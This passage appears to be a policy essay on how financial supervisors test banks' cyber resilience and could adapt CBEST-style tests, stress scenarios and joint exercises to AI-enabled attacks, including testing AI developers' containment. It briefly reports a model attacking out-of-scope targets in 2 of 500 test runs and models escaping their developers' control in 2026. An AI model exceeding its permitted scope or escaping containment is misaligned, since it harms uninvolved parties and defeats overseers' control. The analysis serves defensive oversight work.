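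This holds every operator to the same standard, unlike a threat-led test, which uses scenarios written specifically for each bank. It also settles in advance which attacks are the operator's responsibility and which are the state's. A plant can meet the standard and still be vulnerable to an attacker stronger than the one described, so the authorities have to revise the description as attackers improve. They keep the details secret, so outsiders cannot judge whether the description is demanding enough.

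### Do the tests improve resilience?

The clearest evidence that these tests improve security is that firms fix the weaknesses they find. British supervisors track the fixes after each CBEST assessment, and the ECB reported that some banks had already fixed, or planned to fix, shortcomings found in its stress test. Fixing a weakness that skilled testers have exploited almost certainly makes a firm safer against the same attack. It is much less certain that tested firms suffer fewer or less damaging attacks overall, because the supervisors' published findings don't compare them with similar untested firms.

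The tests find weaknesses in basic security year after year. The Bank of England's *2023 CBEST Thematic* (2023) "again" emphasised basic security practices. FIN.'s *Regulators publish cyber findings for 2024* (2024) reported continued gaps in basic defences, and the 2025 findings were similar. This suggests that firms learn too little from reading about other firms' results. It doesn't show that firms fail to improve after their own tests, because the group of tested firms changes from year to year.

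Regulators could find out more by retesting the same firm with a similar attack and comparing how long its staff take to notice each time. Authorities applying the EU's rules can't test every firm in the same year, so they could also make a rough comparison between incidents at firms tested early in the cycle and incidents at firms still waiting, as long as they didn't test the weakest firms first.

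CBEST tests are also narrow, covering only the agreed services and normally excluding physical attacks and floods of traffic meant to overwhelm a system. The firm being tested pays the testers and has an interest in a good result. The Bank of England asks testers to report any firm that leaves weak systems out of the scope, warns its security team about the test or presses for a more positive report. It also encourages firms to change testers between assessments.

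The tests' infrequency is a bigger problem, because a firm's software and staff change constantly. Twelve weeks of attack every three years covers about 8% of that time. A critic quoted in Professional Security's *Bank of England on cyber defences* called CBEST tests "limited point in time assessments" and argued that firms should use them to supplement their own continuous, partly automated testing.

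Most of the results are confidential. A detailed report would help attackers, so regulators have a good reason to publish only general findings. The Bank of England's *2022 CBEST thematic findings* left the details in an unpublished appendix. Cyprus Mail's *ECB's cyber security test shows room for improvement for banks* (2024) noted that the ECB did not name the banks in its stress test. But this means outsiders can't check whether a particular bank keeps failing in the same way.

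Threat-led tests also tend to use scenarios based on known attacks, and the Bank of England tells intelligence companies to concentrate on what is probable rather than what is theoretically possible. This keeps the tests realistic, but they may miss a method that no attacker has used yet. Stress tests are less vulnerable to this problem because they assume that the attacker got in somehow. The 2022 scenario used no threat intelligence. But the designers of a stress test still have to imagine the damage, and a bank that has rehearsed losing one database may be unprepared to lose its backups and its cloud provider in the same week.

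## How could those methods be used for AI-enabled attacks?

British authorities began adapting their tests to AI in the spring of 2026. On 1 April, in *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*, Bank of England deputy governor Breeden (2026) rejected a parliamentary committee's charge that the Bank was taking a "wait and see" approach. The Bank told the committee it was working AI scenarios into its cyber and operational tests.

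On 15 May the Bank, the Treasury and the FCA, which regulates the conduct of financial firms, issued a joint statement. They judged that frontier models could already do more than a skilled practitioner, faster and at lower cost, and told firms to act in five areas:

- governance and strategy: directors who understand the risk, and money to deal with software that its makers no longer support
- vulnerabilities: ranking and fixing flaws faster and in larger numbers
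- third parties: knowing which outside software and services the firm uses, including open-source code
- protection: limiting what an intruder can reach, if necessary with automated defences
- response and recovery: restoring services quickly after an attack.

The authorities added that they were repeating existing expectations, not creating new ones.

By July the Bank had become more careful about what it said the models could do. Bailey (2026), the Bank's governor, told the committee that success on AISI's ranges didn't show that models could reliably attack well-defended targets. He also thought that high costs and restricted access were holding attackers back. Both limits have since weakened. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy cost $168, and anyone can now download Kimi K3, which has taken over a small simulated network. His point about defended targets still holds, because the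 ranges have no security team.

In the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (July 2026), the Financial Policy Committee described three scenarios without giving them probabilities. In the best one, defenders fix flaws as fast as AI finds them, but only by patching constantly. In the second, large firms cope, but a shared supplier or a telecoms network fails and disrupts several of them at once. In the worst, unfixed flaws pile up and attackers exploit the same ones at many firms. The committee expected much more patching in all three scenarios and warned that the patching itself could become a systemic risk, even without an attack.

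Bailey concluded that AI "raises the bar" for what counts as a severe but plausible scenario. UK Finance (2026), the banking industry's trade body, said the Bank was considering AI scenarios for tests including CBEST and STAR-FS. By late November, the Bank planned to include a frontier AI scenario in its 2027 cyber stress test and was updating CBEST to reflect what attackers can now do, according to Business Quarter's *Bank plans frontier AI stress test* (2026). The Bank also scheduled a December exercise on how authorities would coordinate during simultaneous AI-related incidents. In a survey by the Bank and the FCA, 88% of responding firms expected frontier AI's hacking ability to have a moderate or high impact on their risks within two years.

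On 19 November the British regulators also published draft guidance on cyber resilience. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *UK Regulators Sharpen Expectations For Firms On Cyber Risk And Resilience* (2026) explains that the guidance contains no new rules, but supervisors will give cyber resilience much more weight. Financial firms would judge their own defences against the outcomes in the NCSC's Cyber Assessment Framework, a method regulators already apply to energy and transport.

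### Europe and the international bodies

On 25 June, the European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB), which looks for threats to the EU's whole financial system, issued a formal warning to supervisors (Campagne, *The ECB and ESRB’s wake-up call*, 2026). It wanted operators of important payment and settlement systems to review their security (Regulation Tomorrow, *ESRB warning on frontier AI models and ECB writes to significant institutions*, 2026). The European Central Bank (ECB) had already urged banks in May to strengthen their defences, and it followed up with a letter to the large banks it supervises.

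The ESRB and the Bank of England differ over whether attackers or defenders have the advantage. In July, the Bank thought defenders might, for now, find frontier models easier to use than attackers would. In *Addressing frontier AI models with cyber capabilities from a financial stability perspective* (2026), the ESRB thought defenders would probably gain more in the long run, but it expected attackers to have a decisive advantage in the short to medium term. One reason is that European banks had worse access to the models, which developers first offered mainly to American institutions. Another is that a bank must test a change before making it, whereas an attacker can work by trial and error. The ESRB acknowledged that data on real-world use were limited, so neither view is based on a record of attacks.

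Other bodies are working on common standards. Bailey wrote that a G7 group of cyber experts, which the Bank chairs jointly with the US Treasury, would speed up its work on AI. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally, consulted on twelve practices for using AI safely, including one on cyber risk. Outside finance, the British government has proposed a Cyber Security and Resilience Bill to strengthen the rules for essential services. The bill matters to the Bank because banks can't operate without electricity and telecoms.

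### Repair time and exploit time

Patching worries financial authorities because firms have long relied on a delay between a flaw becoming public and attackers exploiting it. Attackers used to need weeks to produce a working exploit, which gave banks time to test the patch. The ESRB warns that models can cut the delay to hours, partly because a model can study the patch to find the flaw in the old code.

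An illustrative example shows how much the delay matters. A firm gains 40 exposed flaws every 30 days and takes the same time to fix each one. The firm and the attackers both start work on the day a flaw becomes public. The average number of flaws that are both open and exploitable is then

(40 / 30) × (repair time − exploit time)

or zero if the repair comes first.

| Time until an exploit appears | Time to repair | Flaws open and exploitable at any time |
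|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 20 days | 0 |
| 2 days | 20 days | About 24 |
| 2 days | 5 days | About 4 |

In the second row, the firm repairs flaws as fast as before, but the number it has open and exploitable rises from zero to 24. Cutting the repair time to 5 days removes most of them, unless new flaws also appear more often. The Bank of England notes that Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, fixed 423 bugs in one month of 2026, around 20 times its normal rate. If the firm in the example had 200 new flaws every 30 days instead of 40, it would have about 20 open and exploitable even with 5-day repairs.

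Hurried patching can itself cause outages. The ESRB cites the CrowdStrike incident of July 2024, in which a faulty update to security software crashed computers around the world and cost America's 500 largest companies an estimated $5 billion or more. Suppose that carefully tested patches cause an outage 0.25% of the time and rushed ones 1% of the time. With 40 patches a month, rushing raises the expected number of outages from 0.1 a month to 0.4. Suppose also that each exploitable flaw has a 1% chance per month of leading to a break-in. If rushing cuts the number of flaws from 24 to 4, expected break-ins fall from 0.24 a month to 0.04. On average, the firm then has 0.2 fewer break-ins a month but 0.3 more outages. That is worthwhile if an outage lasts an hour and a break-in takes weeks to repair, but not if the outage stops everyone's salary from being paid.

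To have no exploitable flaws, this firm would need to patch within two days. The ESRB uses "unpatchable time windows" for cases in which a firm can't develop, test and install a patch before attackers have an exploit. In such cases, a firm would have to disconnect the machine or switch off the vulnerable feature until the patch was ready. Faster patching doesn't help against a zero-day either.

Firms can measure their repair times, and AI testers can measure how quickly models produce exploits for newly published flaws. Supervisors could therefore compare the two directly, which is harder to do with most other results in either field.

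### Frontier models as the attacking team

Supervisors could update CBEST by having a frontier model carry out the attack. Unlike in AISI's ranges, the model would face a real network with a security team that doesn't know about the test. The testers would record how far the model got, when it set off the first alarm and how long the staff took to remove it. If a human team attacked the same bank with the same objectives, supervisors could also see whether the model was easier or harder to catch than the humans.

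People could learn little about banks in general from a single test, but they would learn more as results accumulated. Suppose 13 banks took such a test, as many as the Bank of England covered in its 2025 summary, and 6 caught the model in time. The exact 95% confidence interval for the share of banks that would catch it in time would run from 19% to 75%. That range is wide, but it would be the first measured estimate of a rate that people now have to guess.

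The testers would need a version of the model that doesn't refuse, which OpenAI offers only to vetted customers. They would also need a good harness, meaning the tools, data and controls around the model. Mondaq's *Frontier AI And Cyber Resilience* describes an FCA review in which financial firms said that the value they got from frontier models depended more on the harness than on the model. A poor harness would make a bank look safer than it is. The article adds that firms have to decide how much internal information to let a model access. If the developer hosts the model, a successful test would leave a record of the bank's weaknesses on the developer's computers.

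Keeping the model within its limits is harder. In AISI's simulated challenges, Astra attacked out-of-scope targets in 2 of 500 runs, even after clear instructions not to use the internet. At that rate, the chance of at least one such attack in 50 runs would be 18% (1 − 0.996⁵⁰). On a bank's live network, the target might be a real supplier or customer.

The testers could require a person to approve each command. If the model issued 500 commands and each approval took two minutes, this would add almost 17 hours, more than doubling the length of GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy. The test would be safer but would no longer show how the bank copes with an attacker working at machine speed. Or the model could attack a copy of the network at full speed, and human testers could then try its route on the live network. The copy would have the same faults as any cyber range, but the human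 test would show whether the route exists on the live network and whether staff notice someone using it.

### Scenarios based on measured ability

The designers of a stress test could base the attackers' abilities on a model's test results instead of inventing them. A scenario based on Zero Energy might assume that an intruder with access to a bank's network takes control of its payment systems in 15 hours, the median for GPT-6.2 Astra. A bank that needs 9 hours to notice and cut off an intruder would pass, but it would fail if the scenario used the model's fastest run, which took a little over 5 hours.

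The designers could also base their assumptions about cost and availability on measurements. At $168 per attack, attempting it at 100 firms would cost about $17,000, so they would have no reason to assume that only one bank is a target. In July the Bank of England, citing AISI, wrote that open-weight models may trail frontier models by only four to eight months, which roughly indicates when ordinary criminals might have the same ability.

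This method needs testers to share detailed results with the people who write the scenarios. Bailey already counts AISI among the Bank's sources of expertise. The method also needs faster stress tests, because the Bank's current one will take about 15 months from launch to published findings. If the length of hacking task that models can complete kept doubling every 4.7 months, as AISI estimated in February, it would grow about ninefold in that time (2^(15/4.7) ≈ 9), and a scenario that was severe at launch could be ordinary by the time the findings were published.

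The designers could deal with this by asking firms to work through the same attack at several speeds, such as over 48, 15 and 5 hours. Each firm would then learn the speed at which its response fails. When a faster model appeared, the firm could compare the new measurement with that limit.

### Working backwards from a failed service

A reverse stress test starts from a failure and asks what could cause it. The bank that pays two million salaries might begin by assuming that it has paid nobody for three days. Its staff would work out which systems would have to fail together to cause this, how an attacker could reach them, and which of those steps a current model has already completed in a test. The bank would then have a short list of combinations of failures it can't survive, and could see where another barrier or backup would help most.

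This method requires an accurate map of the systems and suppliers behind each service, which many firms would find difficult to draw. Firms don't need to forecast how attackers will behave, because losing a given system has the same effect whether a person or an AI model destroys it. For example, losing the main database and its backups might stop payments for three days in either case.

Under new British guidance, regulators expect firms to be able to rebuild critical systems from scratch without relying on backups that an attacker may have corrupted, according to The Paypers' *FCA, BoE, and PRA issue cyber resilience guidance*. The Bank of England is considering whether to set higher expectations for the most important systems. These could include a "bare metal rebuild", in which staff reinstall everything on empty machines in an isolated environment, or a stand-in facility that provides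 a minimum service in the meantime.

Suppose the invented bank runs payments on 300 servers and can rebuild two an hour. A full rebuild would take 150 hours, far longer than its 24-hour impact tolerance. If 30 servers were enough to pay salaries and nothing else, the bank could rebuild those in 15 hours. A reverse test would show that the bank should identify those 30 in advance.

### Attacks on many firms at once

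Most threat-led tests examine one firm at a time, so they can't show what happens when several firms need the same help. For example, an incident response company might be able to work for five banks at once and need four days for each. In separate tests, every bank would record a recovery time of four days. If 20 banks called on the same morning, the last five would wait 12 days for work to start.

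An exercise with many firms would measure these shortages and show who gets help first. It would also test decisions that affect other firms, such as disconnecting from a supplier that may be infected. The Bank's July report includes both problems in its scenarios, since suppliers may be unable to support every client at once and a precautionary shutdown can spread disruption as effectively as an attack. In October the financial sector simulated a failure at a global cloud provider. The exercise planned for December adds AI and concurrent incidents, but it is for the authorities rather than the firms.

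These exercises need the suppliers to take part. The ECB's *Financial Stability Review* (2026) warns about heavy reliance on a small group of outside providers, and *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges* (Milliken and Seers) reports that the Bank drew a similar lesson from recent outages at Microsoft and Google. Britain has a regime for supervising "critical third parties", suppliers whose failure could threaten the financial system, and in July Bailey expected the Treasury to name the first ones within days. EU firms keep registers of their technology suppliers under DORA, but the ESRB warns that these may miss suppliers' own suppliers and open-source components, where a shared flaw could easily go unnoticed.

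The organisers would also have to choose how many firms to hit. A flaw in software that every bank uses could affect all of them, whereas 20 separate attacks would probably succeed at only some. Both kinds of exercise are useful, but they test different things. Everyone waits for one vendor's patch when the flaw is shared, while separate attacks leave firms competing for investigators and the authorities having to work out whether the attacks are connected.

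### Testing the developers themselves

The same methods could be used to test the companies that make the models. A test modelled on CBEST could have two parts. In one, accredited attackers would try to steal a model's parameters or take over a trusted customer's account. In the other, they would imitate a model trying to escape from its test environment, and the developer's staff would have to notice and stop the attempt. This would measure how well the developer controls its models, rather than what the models can do.

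Developers could also have something like an impact tolerance. OpenAI's monitoring targets allow about an hour to stop the most worrying activity. If a regulator made this a limit on the time between the first unauthorised action and the shutdown, testers could safely simulate an escape at three in the morning and time the response.

A bank sets its own tolerance because it knows its service best and suffers when the service fails. When a model escapes, as at Hugging Face, much of the damage falls on others, so the developer has less reason to set a strict limit and a public authority would have to set it. A time limit also makes no sense for some kinds of harm. A developer can't recover stolen parameters the way a bank can restore payments after a day, so the only sensible tolerance for such a theft is zero.

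These tests would need testers who can handle a dangerous model securely and an authority that can require developers to take part. The EU has some of the necessary powers, while Britain would have to ask developers to cooperate. Milliken and Seers report that Bailey wants more international cooperation, especially with China, on testing models before and after their release. Without that cooperation, strict rules in one country would not cover developers in another.

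### Where the comparison breaks down

A bank can estimate its losses on mortgages from decades of defaults, but nobody has a comparable record of attacks made with AI. The FCA received reports of 38 cyber incidents in October 2026, the second-highest monthly total in five years, but that total doesn't separate attacks that depended on a model from those that would have happened anyway. This lack of data is a strong argument against using AI scenarios to estimate losses or calculate how much capital a bank should hold. Stress scenarios and reverse tests are still useful for finding weaknesses, because a firm can test whether it could recover from an attack within 24 hours without knowing how likely the attack is.

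Attackers also adapt, whereas a recession does not. A criminal group looks for the least prepared bank, and it may first read the published findings of a stress test. A firm that rehearses the same scenario every year could become very good at stopping an attack that no one is planning. The best reply to this objection is that some of the methods adapt too. Human testers and models both change their approach when something blocks them, and a reverse test covers any route that ends in the same failure. The objection applies most to scenarios with a fixed attack path, but these are still worth running if the designers change the path each time and firms also work backwards from the harm.

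The strongest argument against using models as attackers is the danger to live systems. Human testers can break things too, and regulators accept that risk because a control group can stop the test. But the control group needs minutes to react, and a model could delete a database in seconds. Developers had strong reasons to contain their models but failed to do so several times in 2026, and a bank's control group has less experience with such models than the developers do. For now, these risks rule out letting a frontier model attack a bank's live network without a person approving each command. Using one with that approval, or on a copy of the network, is still reasonable.

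A shortage of specialist testers would limit all five methods, some more than others. Developers and banks would compete for the same people. Models could relieve some of the shortage by doing routine work, such as searching for exposed machines, at very low cost, but people would still have to set the limits, judge the results and explain them to the board. Reverse tests and joint exercises need fewer specialists because they depend mostly on staff who know how their own services work. A regulator that can't recruit enough specialists should start with those two methods and reserve the specialists it has for the largest banks and the developers closest to the frontier.

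The last objection is that the organisations most at risk may never take these tests. No supervisor checks how long the freight company takes to install a patch, because it isn't a bank. The NCSC's Peter Haigh thought the newest models could perhaps already compromise some British company networks, and an attacker who can choose among thousands of firms has little reason to pick one that rehearses for attacks. Even within finance, the Bank of England expects many smaller firms to struggle, because they have fewer specialists and can't easily afford faster patching.

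Testing AI developers is a partial solution, because better control of a model protects everyone its users might attack, including firms that CBEST does not test. It does not protect against models that criminals have already downloaded. Joint exercises can help smaller firms indirectly if they lead large suppliers to fix flaws sooner, because small customers get the patches too, though someone still has to install them. The Bank's Financial Policy Committee has suggested that the difficulties of smaller firms may strengthen the case for practical support tools and shared defences. It welcomed a plan by GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, for a national system that would use AI to defend networks at machine speed. It also welcomed an NCSC toolkit that helps sole traders and small organisations with basic cyber security.
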